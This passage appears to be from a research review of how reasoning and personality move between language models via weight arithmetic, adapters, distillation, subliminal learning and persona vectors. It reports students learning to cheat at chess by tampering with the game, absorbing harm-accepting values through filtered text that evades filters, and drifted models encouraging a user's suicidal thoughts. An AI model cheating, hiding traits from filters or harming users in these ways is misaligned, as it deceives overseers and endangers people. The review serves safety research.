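The vector alone raised nine of the ten scores, but most of the gains are small and each comes from a single run. In a separate test of the 1.5B model, the same comparison on GSM8K gave a gain of 3.7 points instead of 4.9. That test also used three altered versions of the problems, with larger numbers, irrelevant details or shuffled sentences. The vector alone added 2.6 to 3.7 points on these, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on the exact wording of GSM8K.

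The gain on BigBenchHard is the largest, but it nearly disappears in the 7B model. A score of 6.7 percent is so low that the small model may not have been giving its answers in the expected format. Zbeeb and colleagues mention that the vector made the model's formatting more consistent.

It is also unclear how much reasoning there was to transfer. The GRPO model scored only 46.8 percent on GSM8K with the step-by-step prompt, 1.7 points more than the unchanged recipient scored without that prompt. On HumanEval, the GRPO model did worse than the recipient.

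### What does subtracting the reasoning vector show?

When Zbeeb and colleagues subtracted the vector from the 1.5B model, its GSM8K score fell to 33.4 percent, even with the step-by-step prompt. They treat this as strong evidence that the vector carries reasoning ability. But a large enough change to a model's weights in almost any direction will damage the model. They didn't subtract a random vector of the same size, so we don't know how much of the fall is specific to the reasoning vector.

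The vector may also include the effects of fine-tuning, depending on how the two source models were trained. If they were trained separately from the same base, the vector is the change from reinforcement learning minus the change from fine-tuning. For example, if reinforcement learning changes two weights by (0, 2) and fine-tuning changes them by (3, 0), the vector is (−3, 2). Adding it applies the first change and reverses the second. Subtracting it would therefore add the effects of fine-tuning, which could be part of what lowers the model's score. Those effects would include any habit of writing short textbook answers, so the vector could also affect style.

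The paper is ambiguous about whether reinforcement learning came after fine-tuning. In one place, it describes the GRPO model as "further trained" on the data, which would mean that it did and that the vector contains only the change from reinforcement learning.

One of the paper's examples shows why final answers aren't enough to judge the reasoning. In the problem, fellowship applicants go through several rounds of selection. With the vector subtracted, the model applies one round to the wrong group and gets 23 fellowships. With the vector added, it gets 294, which the paper treats as correct. But this solution gives 240 as the number of people who failed the second stage, then uses 360 for the same group a few lines later. Either the problem is misprinted or that solution also contains a mistake.

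### Training the two stages in sequence

Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, avoided the ambiguity by training the stages one after the other. They first fine-tuned a model on a set of documents, then used reinforcement learning to train it to use what it had learned. The difference between the second stage and the first is their skill vector. They then fine-tuned the original model on new documents and added the vector:

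$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{new documents}} + (\theta_{\text{RL}} - \theta_{\text{SFT}})$$

An example with software tools shows what "skill" means here. A user asks to download a post from a private Instagram account. The fine-tuned model calls the right tool, but when the tool returns an error, the model calls other tools that don't exist. With the skill vector added, the model handles the error sensibly, although it learned about the tools from the same documents.

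With the vector, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 56.9 percent of questions about passages it had memorised from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, compared with 47.0 percent for the best earlier method. The vector also added 8.0 points on questions about much longer documents. On ToolBench, which tests the use of software tools, it raised the success rate by an average of 10.3 points. The success rate also rose on kinds of tool that had not appeared in the reinforcement learning.

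To see why this works, Tang and colleagues compared the weight changes from the two stages after training a model on five long documents. The cosine similarity was close to zero in almost every layer. Unrelated vectors this long would also have a similarity near zero, but the low similarity isn't automatic, because two separate rounds of fine-tuning produced clearly correlated changes.

This suggests that learning facts and learning to use them change a model's weights in different ways. That fits the finding that a few trained numbers can reproduce much of what reinforcement learning adds, while learning from examples takes a larger change. But near-orthogonal weight changes can still affect the same behaviour, as near-orthogonal directions in activations can. The comparison also didn't test personality, since neither training stage was meant to change the model's character and the tests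 measured correct answers and successful tool use.

### Adding personality traits

In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) applied weight arithmetic to the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each trait, they fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 dialogues showing a high level of the trait and another on 10,000 showing a low level. They then subtracted the original model's weights from each copy's weights, which gave ten personality vectors.

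They interviewed each model with a standard personality questionnaire, and GPT scored the answers from 1 to 5. The scores had correlations above 0.9 with the strength of the vector. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. At twice the normal strength, the low-agreeableness model called the reader "a pawn in my game". Scores on a general test of instruction-following stayed stable as the strength varied.

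When Sun and colleagues combined traits by adding five vectors at once, the average correlation between the intended and measured levels fell to about 0.58. Randomly dropping half of each vector's entries and enlarging the rest raised the correlation to 0.65, still below the 0.83 they got from describing the personality in the prompt.

The ten vectors were also similar to each other, with cosines above 0.3, probably because they all contain the effects of training on dialogues, whatever the personality. Subtracting a high-trait vector lowered that trait, as expected. The paper claims that subtracting a low-trait vector raised the trait, but the scores it reports fell for all five traits, from 4.24 to 3.60 for agreeableness. Some of these models also started answering that, as an AI, they had no feelings. Subtracting the vectors seems to have removed some general ability to talk like a person,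 which is consistent with the vectors sharing the effects of dialogue training.

Subtracting the low-trait model from the high-trait one would probably give a cleaner vector, because much of what the two models share would cancel out. Zbeeb and colleagues subtracted a sibling instead of the base model for the same reason.

### Personality in small adapters

A full weight difference is as large as the model itself. A low-rank adapter is a much smaller alternative. It leaves the original weights alone and learns a change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices:

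$$\Delta W = BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 64, $B$ has 64 columns and $A$ has 64 rows, so together they contain about 524,000 numbers. Researchers can scale the resulting change by any amount, reverse its sign, or add it to other such changes.

In one set of experiments, researchers trained ten such adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one to raise and one to lower each Big Five trait. All ten worked, and each changed its own trait more than it changed the other four. Reversing the adapter that raised neuroticism had about the same effect as using the one that lowered it. When the researchers combined the adapters for low conscientiousness and high extraversion, each trait ended up close to where its adapter had put it alone. Even rank-1 adapters, which have 8,192 numbers for a matrix of this size, worked well.

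Single adapters did little or no harm to scores on MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), GSM8K or TruthfulQA. With five adapters at once, MMLU scores became much more likely to fall when the strengths added up to more than about 2. Larger models tolerated a higher total strength.

The control may be the most useful result for separating reasoning from personality. The researchers trained another adapter in the same way, but with instructions to leave all five traits unchanged. It still changed the model's behaviour. In particular, it increased how often the model apologised for mistakes it hadn't made, by almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did. So the training procedure can change a model's manner even when nobody intends it to, and there is no reason to assume that reasoning training is different.

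### Finding a personality by removing weights

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, changed personality without training any weights. They ran a small set of texts typical of one personality through a model and gave each weight a score:

$$S_{ij} = |w_{ij}| \times \text{average size of input } j$$

Ye and colleagues kept the highest-scoring weights in each row and set the rest to zero. For example, if a row has weights (0.5, −2, 1) and average inputs (4, 0.5, 1.5), multiplying each weight's size by its average input gives scores of 2, 1 and 1.5. If one weight is removed, it is the −2, which is the largest in size but has a low average input on this personality's texts. Setting weights to zero is equivalent to adding a weight difference that cancels them. Ye and colleagues also made a contrastive version for opposite personalities,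 which favours weights whose inputs differ most between the two.

Much of the testing used Myers-Briggs, a popular but scientifically weak system that sorts people into 16 personality types. With 60 percent of the weights removed, the better of two scoring methods produced the intended type 75 percent of the time. The effect was smaller on a test that asked Llama-2-13B to pick the power-seeking answer. The best mask scored 56.5 percent, compared with 41.0 percent for a prompt and 64.0 percent for fine-tuning.

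Masking lowered Llama-3-8B's MMLU score from 37.8 percent to 36.9 or 36.2, depending on the method. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a short text, the score fell from 67.5 percent to 66.8 or 65.3. These losses in general ability are small, but the unmasked model already did badly on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent. Neither test requires a long chain of reasoning.

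The word "subnetwork" suggests more separation than Ye and colleagues found. Masks for opposite types, such as introvert and extravert, differed in only 0.75 to 1.34 percent of positions on average. Restoring one early weight matrix in a masked model moved all four Myers-Briggs dimensions back towards the original personality. Ye and colleagues used each mask on the model it came from, so their results concern separating personalities within a model, not moving them between models.

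### Has anyone added both to one model?

None of these studies added a reasoning difference and a personality difference to the same model and scored both. On the personality side, Sun and colleagues came closest in another experiment, where they added personality vectors together with the weight differences of models trained for role-play, Korean or images. A model playing Beethoven, for example, went from 2.4 to 3.9 on extraversion. They did not include a reasoning model. They also compared activations on GSM8K problems before and after personality training and found little change, but similar activations don't guarantee similar solutions.

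On the reasoning side, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonAny*, combined a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with models specialised in safety, medicine or finance. Safety training affects how a model responds to harmful requests, so it is the nearest of the three to personality. These are some of their results with 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, where a lower harmfulness score is better:

| Model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | Harmfulness |
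|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model | 69.42 | 13.33 | 1.18 |
| Reasoning model | 87.23 | 60.00 | 1.91 |
| Both differences added | 62.17 | 6.67 | 2.31 |
| Selected parts of both added | 86.28 | 33.33 | 1.19 |

Simply adding the differences produced a model that was worse than either source at mathematics and more harmful. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues measured how sensitive each model's training loss was to each weight. They kept the 5 percent of the reasoning difference where sensitivity was lowest and the 5 percent of the safety difference where it was highest, left out any weights that appeared in both, and added what remained. This preserved safety and GSM8K accuracy, but on the much harder AIME competition problems the merged model scored just over half as high as the reasoning model.

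Some of the paper's results for simple addition may be wrong, though. It gives the same GSM8K score, 62.17, when the second model is the medical one, and several other scores also match to two decimal places. Two different combinations are very unlikely to produce so many identical scores.

It should be fairly easy to test reasoning and personality vectors together, because Zbeeb and colleagues added their reasoning vector to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Sun and colleagues made personality vectors for the same model. Researchers could compare four versions: the original, one with the reasoning vector, one with the agreeableness vector and one with both. They would need to count checks and backtracks as well as correct answers, and score agreeableness in ordinary conversation as well as in mathematics. If the reasoning vector changed only reasoning, the agreeableness vector changed only agreeableness,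 and each had the same effect with or without the other, that would be good evidence that the two can be changed separately in this model.

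## When one model is trained on another's output, does personality travel with reasoning?

Weight differences can be transferred only between closely related models, but distillation works between any two because the student learns only from the teacher's text. It is also the usual way to transfer reasoning. DeepSeek, for example, trained small models on R1's output. Students pick up their teacher's habits along with its ability, and sometimes only the habits. They can also acquire preferences and values that never appear in their training text.

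### What do students learn from reasoning traces?

A reasoning trace has content (its numbers, facts and deductions) and structure (the order in which it tries things, checks them and changes course). In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) altered the traces they used for training to find out which matters more. Student models did nearly as well when trained on incorrect traces or on traces without keywords such as "wait", but the structure of the traces was critical.

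A model can learn to reason from wrong answers. If the student can already do the arithmetic, a trace with a wrong sum still shows it when to check a result and when to start again. This fits the evidence that base models have many of the skills they need and mostly have to learn when to use them.

The result for keywords seems to conflict with Vitenko's finding that blocking such words lowered a model's score, but Vitenko blocked words the model had already learned to use. Li and colleagues' students never saw the words and could learn to reconsider using different ones.

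Distillation can also remove reasoning habits. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 40,000 chemistry traces written by another developer's model, Kimi K3. Before training, Qwen3-8B backtracked in every trace, about 11.9 times per 1,000 tokens. Kimi K3 backtracked only 0.23 times per 1,000 tokens in its traces, and the student's rate fell to 0.27 after training on them. Kimi K3 may not usually reason this way, since the prompt asked for a concise trace under fixed headings and gave it the correct product of the reaction. The student copied the style of the traces, whatever the teacher's usual habits were, so developers can influence a student's reasoning style by changing how they prompt the teacher.

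### Copying the manner without the ability

A student model can copy the surface style of its teacher's reasoning without reasoning as well. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) compared students of several teachers and found that each student reasoned at about the same length as its teacher. Kimi K3 reasoned briefly and well, but its student seems to have learned only the brevity. In one task, the student had to answer as Mervin, a grumpy neighbour who had installed Ring doorbells. It wrote a 155-token trace about the practical question, missed the rule about Mervin's personality and answered out of character. In this example, a reasoning habit learned from the teacher affected how well the student could play a persona.

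*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) found a similar effect with models that can switch long reasoning on or off. Each student wrote its own answers and learned from the probabilities a teacher gave each token. When the teacher had its thinking mode on, students wrote answers 2.7 to 5.8 times as long as before, even with their own thinking mode off. In the worst case, 69.9 percent of answers contained a stray token left over from thinking mode. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct gained 13.8 points from a thinking teacher and 3.6 from a copy of itself. Much of the larger gain probably came from the student thinking at length when it was supposed to answer directly.

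Students copy smaller details too. According to *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), a distilled model used human-sounding words and logical connectors about as often as its teacher, R1. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports that students reproduce their teacher's characteristic sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, even after the researchers removed formatting markers. In *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026), a coding model trained on the work of Claude 3.7 Sonnet inherited its teacher's whole repertoire of actions, but its successful attempts resembled the teacher's only slightly more than its failed attempts did (0.204 against 0.193 on a measure of shared tool use).

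Some evidence suggests that distillation changes more than wording. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) examined which sentences of a trace a model's attention heads concentrate on. After a Llama model was trained on traces from a distilled Qwen model, these sentences matched the teacher's more closely, with agreement rising from 0.70 to 0.78 on one measure. The increases were small, and we would need to compare this student with one trained on another model's traces to know how much of them came from this teacher.

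All of these habits are visible in the training text, and a teacher's warmth or hedging could spread in the same way. Visible traits are easier to remove than hidden ones. If the content of individual steps matters as little as Li and colleagues found, a developer could rewrite the traces in a neutral tone, keep their structure and lose little of the benefit.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can acquire a trait from text unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, the researchers prompt the teacher to love an animal, such as owls or cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that isn't just numbers in the right format. They then train a student on the remaining replies, without the prompt, and ask the student to name its favourite animal.

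The size of the effect depends on the animal and the training settings. In one replication, reported in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned cats in 9.5 percent of its answers before training. After training on 10,000 replies from a cat-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 39.0 percent, with answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work also found the effect when the teacher wrote code or chains of reasoning instead of numbers.

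Subliminal learning mostly fails when the teacher and student start from different models. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues could not pass a love of owls from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), however, Feng, Springer and colleagues found a small effect across models when they trained two students on the same million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

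### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for why a shared starting point helps. Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights $\theta_0$, and a small amount of training changes the teacher's weights by $\Delta_T$. Take any input at all, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, its weights change by

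$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T$$

To see whether this step goes the same way as the teacher's, multiply the two changes entry by entry and add up the results:

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S \approx \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The right-hand side is a square, so it can't be negative. This means that a small enough step towards the teacher's outputs, on any input, can't move the student against the change that gave the teacher its trait.

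For example, take the two-weight model from the section on weight arithmetic, which starts at (2, 1) and moves to (2.5, 0.6) when it learns to solve equations. Suppose the model multiplies each weight by one of two inputs and adds the results. On the inputs (1, 1), which needn't have anything to do with equations, the teacher gives 3.1 and the untrained student gives 3. With a learning rate of 0.5, the student adds 0.05 to each weight. The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the step as a whole goes slightly towards the teacher, because 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.05 × (−0.4) = 0.005, which is positive.

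If the student starts at (1, 3) instead, it outputs 4. Training it toward 3.1 subtracts 0.45 from each weight. The same sum is now −0.045, so the student's output gets closer to the teacher's while its weights move against the change that taught the teacher to solve equations.

The argument covers only a single small step, and it doesn't show that the step is large enough to notice. It also assumes that the teacher's trait comes from a change in its weights. Feng and colleagues repeated a small demonstration by Cloud and colleagues that fits this assumption. A teacher network with three spare outputs that had no task learned to classify handwritten digits. A student with the same starting weights was trained only to match those spare outputs on images of random noise, and it learned to classify digits even though its training included no images of them.

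In the experiment with numbers, however, the teacher's trait comes from a prompt, so its weights are the same as the student's. Blank and colleagues explain this case with a steering vector, the average change that the prompt causes in the teacher's activations. They found that training gives the student a similar vector. Removing the vector from the prompted teacher while it wrote numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Undoing the change along the student's own learned vector removed more than half of the behaviour.

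This would also explain why the effect rarely crosses between models. A steering vector for cats has a small, accidental influence on which numbers a model writes, and that influence depends on the model's coordinates. Blank and colleagues found that steering OLMo-3-7B towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen wrote with the same trait. In effect, training on the numbers copies a steering vector between models that use the same coordinates.

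### Is subliminal learning an artefact of low-rank adapters?

Nief and colleagues argued that whether a model picks up another model's preference for an animal depends on how it is trained. They ran about 10,000 experiments, mostly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, varying the rank of the adapter (how many independent directions of change it can make to each weight matrix). The effect was weak at low ranks, peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 32 for wolves, and then declined. It disappeared under full fine-tuning, which updates all of the model's weights. Blank and colleagues also found no preference for the animals after full fine-tuning in three model families.

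Feng and colleagues traced the low-rank end of this pattern to the learning rate. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate throughout, but low-rank adapters need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues chose the best rate for each rank, the lowest ranks showed the strongest effect. They also found that full fine-tuning could transfer the preference given enough different examples:

| Student | Number sequences | Animal | Preference after training |
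|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 25,800 | Cat | 87% |
| Full fine-tuning | 25,800 | Cat | 3% |
| Rank 8 | 10,000 | Cat | 62% |
| Rank 128 | 10,000 | Cat | 0% |
| Rank 128, with a penalty on large weights | 10,000 | Cat | 78% |
| Full fine-tuning | 1,000,000 | Owl | 86% |

Feng and colleagues suggest that a preference for cats is a simple change that helps a little in predicting every number sequence. A student with plenty of capacity and few examples can memorise the sequences instead. Restricting the student's capacity, or giving it more sequences than it can easily memorise, makes the simple change a better solution than memorising. Repeating the same 10,000 sequences for 40 rounds had much less effect on high-rank students than adding new sequences.

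This is good evidence against the claim that the effect depends on low-rank adapters. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) supports this conclusion with results from Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images as well as text. The trait was almost as strong at rank 256 as at rank 8, and fully fine-tuned students still generated cats more often than the original model. Developers therefore can't rely on full fine-tuning to prevent subliminal learning, particularly in large distillation runs. However, Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the strongest preference, which a developer wouldn't do. When they chose the rates at which students best predicted new number sequences, the preferences for owls and dogs stayed weak at every rank.

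Nief and colleagues also found that the student's preference depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. A student trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned cats in 39.0 percent of its answers with that prompt, but in only 1.0 percent with a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. Turning the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt restored most of the effect. This finding still stands, because Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same default prompt as in training and so didn't address it.

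A preference that disappears when one sentence of the prompt changes is hard to call a stable tendency, which matters for whether subliminal learning can transfer a personality. But the open-weight models may be unusually fragile. Nief and colleagues acknowledge that Cloud and colleagues found strong, consistent effects in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so outside researchers can't check what made the difference.

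### Skills can travel through unrelated text too

Subliminal learning can transfer skills as well as preferences. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen3.6 model to count the letters in strings of unusual words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3 to 97.6 percent. This teacher then answered 11,000 ordinary instructions, and the researchers removed anything related to counting or spelling. A student trained on the remaining answers counted letters correctly 44.1 percent of the time. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6 percent. When both teacher and student had adapters only on their attention weights, the student reached 59.8 percent.

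A single steering vector doesn't fully explain this. The best vector Dubiński and colleagues could train raised accuracy to 48.8 percent, but it produced no correct answers when the counts were higher than any in training, while the subliminal student still got 11.1 percent right. So a preference for cats may be close to one direction in the activations, but even a modest skill seems to require more than one.

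They also tested students on a task with many steps. They steered a teacher to cheat at chess against an opponent so strong that the only way to win was to tamper with the game, and had it write number sequences. Students trained on those sequences tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model and at most 7.3 percent for students of teachers steered with random vectors. Willingness to cheat is closer to character than letter counting is, and it affected what the model did over a whole game.

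In both experiments, the teacher and student started from the same model. Developers often distil between different models, so it matters more in practice whether a teacher's values can transfer to an unrelated student.

### Do a teacher's values reach unrelated students?

Tone and values can pass between model families when the training data is ordinary text, which can carry clues to them. In what Draganov and colleagues call phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference for, say, Catholicism answers everyday instructions. The researchers remove every answer that a rule or another language model flags as related to that preference, but student models from other families still acquire it.

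Feng and colleagues found a likely reason. About one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". A newer model used as the filter rejected about half of a sample of those answers, compared with 2 percent of the others. When the researchers regenerated the data with the newer filter, student models named Catholicism about half as often. So some traits that seem invisible are only hard to notice, and whether a filter catches them depends on how capable the filter model is.

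*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) is the most direct test with reasoning. Using only 22 short scenarios, they trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people to reach a goal and another to avoid it. Both copies answered exam questions about as well as the original. All three versions then answered the same science and technology questions step by step. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers, none of which involved harmful requests, and used them to train students from other model families.

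To measure the students' values, they used ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation chooses between its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. Here are the results for two students, in percent:

| Student | Teacher | Chose to avoid harm | Accuracy on new exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 45.6 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-avoiding | 58.7 | 56.0 |
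| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1 | 64.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Original | 44.7 | 62.3 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-avoiding | 51.5 | 64.2 |

The students became more or less willing to accept harm depending on which model had taught them to answer science questions, while their accuracy stayed similar. This is half of a double dissociation between values and ability at the level of training data. We don't know whether the choice of teacher also changed their reasoning style, because Tang and Yen didn't count how often the students checked their work or backtracked.

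The effect was weaker when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, and it nearly disappeared when the student was Granite. Students of different teachers showed no consistent difference on tests of whether a model complies with harmful requests, so they seem to have acquired a particular way of weighing goals against people's welfare rather than becoming more or less cautious in general. Tang and Yen didn't score warmth, humour or how the students described themselves.

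The clues in the text are very hard to see. At about 2 percent of positions, the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens. The tokens at these positions were often ordinary words. For example, 35 percent of the uses of "how" in the harm-accepting teacher's answers were at these positions, compared with none in the harm-avoiding teacher's. When Tang and Yen left these positions out of the training, the difference in harm avoidance between the two students fell from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5 and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions had little effect.

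Tang and Yen had three other models paraphrase the teachers' answers, but in all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the harm-avoiding teacher's student still avoided harm more often. The rewriters also influenced the students. When Ministral-8B rewrote the original teacher's answers, the Qwen2.5 student avoided harm 14.5 points less often than before any training, and when Granite rewrote them, it avoided harm 18.6 points more often. A developer who paraphrases traces to remove the teacher's tone may therefore add the rewriter's values while keeping some of the teacher's.

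Removing the teacher's text didn't prevent the transfer either. In another experiment, the students wrote their own answers and the teacher only scored them. The Qwen2.5 student avoided harm 28.4 percent of the time with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8 percent with the harm-avoiding one, a much smaller gap than with the teachers' own text. Most of the gap came from the harm-accepting teacher, since the student avoided harm 35.5 percent of the time with the original teacher.

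Tang and Yen also tried to correct the students afterwards with preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The harm-accepting teacher's Qwen2.5 student improved from 31.0 to 39.3 percent and the original teacher's student from 45.6 to 52.1, so the gap between them narrowed only from 14.6 to 12.8 points.

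## Is a model's personality also a direction in its activations?

Tang and Yen's students became either more or less willing to accept harm, while their exam accuracy stayed about the same. If models represent such tendencies as directions in their activations, researchers could watch a trait change during training, and perhaps change it without disturbing the model's reasoning. Researchers have found such directions for several traits, and another for an assistant's whole default character. These directions predict behaviour fairly well but are less reliable for controlling it.

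### Making a persona vector

Anthropic's automated pipeline for producing persona vectors needs only a trait's name and a plain-language description of it. The pipeline writes some prompts that encourage the trait and others that discourage it, and the model answers both kinds. Another language model then rates how strongly each answer expresses the trait, because a model told to flatter the user, for example, won't always do it. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) also describes this rating step. Like the backtracking vectors, a persona vector is a difference of means, here the mean activation for answers that show the trait minus the mean for answers that don't. It can also pick up unintended differences between the two sets of answers, such as a theatrical tone in the "evil" ones.

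Anthropic tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, focusing on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and a tendency to make things up. It also experimented with politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. Adding the evil vector made a model write about unethical acts, and adding the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user.

The vectors can also predict behaviour. When the researchers varied the system prompt from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, activation along the trait's vector, measured before the model began its answer, rose and predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait.

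Movement along a vector during training shows that the model's character is changing, sometimes for surprising reasons. In one experiment, a model trained on wrong answers to mathematics questions became more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to make things up in unrelated conversations. This complicates Li and colleagues' finding that students can learn to reason from incorrect traces. Such traces may teach good reasoning habits and still damage the student's character, so developers who use them should test both reasoning and character.

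Anthropic also used the vectors to predict how training data would change a model's traits before training. The researchers estimated how much each of a set of real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset, would strengthen a trait. Models trained on the highest-scoring conversations showed more of the trait than models trained on random ones, and models trained on the lowest-scoring conversations usually showed less. The method still worked after a language model had filtered out conversations that openly displayed the trait. Developers could therefore try using persona vectors to detect the hidden clues that carry a teacher model's values past text filters, although these experiments didn't test that.

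Steering a model against a bad trait after training reduces its ability, so Anthropic tried adding the trait's vector during training and removing it afterwards. While the vector is in place, the model can fit the bad data without changing its weights to become, say, more sycophantic. This "preventative steering" limited the change in character with little or no loss on MMLU. But MMLU measures knowledge and ability, so the result doesn't show whether the model's reasoning style stayed the same.

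### A map of 275 characters

A persona vector describes one trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the whole default character, the helpful assistant that users normally meet. In Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, they compared it with 275 other characters, including a consultant, a jester, a ghost and a hive.

For each character, Lu and colleagues wrote five system prompts and combined each with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. The questions were ones that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. A language model then sorted the answers into those that fully played the role, those that partly played it while still identifying as an AI, and those that didn't play it. Lu and colleagues discarded the last group and averaged the middle-layer activations separately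 for full and partial role-play. This gave between 377 and 463 character vectors per model.

They then calculated the principal components, the directions along which the characters differ most. Between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70 percent of the variation among characters. In ordinary conversations, though, the components of this space accounted for only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activations. Most of the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the answers.

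The first component was nearly the same in all three models. It ranged from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as the bard and the ghost, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. Lu and colleagues placed the default assistant on each component using a scale where 0 and 1 are the two most extreme characters. The default was 0.03 from one end of the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine. Because the default was extreme on only the first of these ten components, the researchers interpreted that component as similarity to the assistant.

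The component might also partly measure how completely a model is playing any role, because the data included both full and partial performances. But Lu and colleagues got a similar first component when they repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of characters. It ran from "flippant" and "bitter" to "calm", "conscientious" and "methodical". "Conscientious" and "methodical" could easily describe a way of reasoning as well as a personality.

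For their experiments, the researchers used a simpler direction, which they call the Assistant Axis. It is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average activation over fully played characters. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to fully adopt a role. The unsteered Qwen model, told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, answered that Alibaba had developed it. After steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Under stronger steering, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, poetic prose.

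The axis also affects what base models write. Lu and colleagues extracted it from the instruction-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the matching base models and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The base models wrote more about supportive and professional work, such as therapy and consulting, and less about religious purposes. By contrast, Ward and colleagues' backtracking vectors had no effect on backtracking in a base model. The comparison isn't quite fair, since any base model can write about consultants but few write long traces full of backtracking. Still, the assistant's character seems to draw on something the model learned before its training as an assistant.

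### Keeping a model near its default character

A model doesn't always stay at the assistant end of the axis. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models being tested stayed close to their default in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away when users described emotional troubles or pressed them on whether they were conscious.

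The user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far that position had moved since the model's last answer. The position therefore depends mostly on what the user has just asked. This fits poorly with the definition of personality as tendencies that are stable across unrelated tasks.

Drift matters because models further from the assistant end were more likely to answer a harmful request on the next turn (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). But distance from the assistant doesn't determine which character has replaced it. The demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, although both were about equally far from the assistant.

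To limit drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which changes an activation only if it falls too low on the axis:

$$h' = h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the activation's projection onto it, and $\tau$ is the minimum projection allowed. Suppose a model's activations have two numbers each, the axis is (0.6, 0.8), and the minimum is 2. The activation (3, 1) has a projection of 2.6, so capping leaves it unchanged, whereas ordinary steering would shift it. The activation (1, 0.5) has a projection of 1, which is 1 below the minimum, so capping adds $1 \cdot v$ and gives (1.6, 1.3), which has a projection of 2. Ordinary steering would shift this activation too.

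The researchers set the minimum near the default assistant's average position and applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent on prompts that tell a model to play a character who would agree to harmful requests. Scores did not fall overall on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, school mathematics (GSM8K) and emotional intelligence, and a few settings raised some scores slightly. In one simulated conversation, the uncapped Llama model eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. With capping, it identified the danger and suggested contact with other people.

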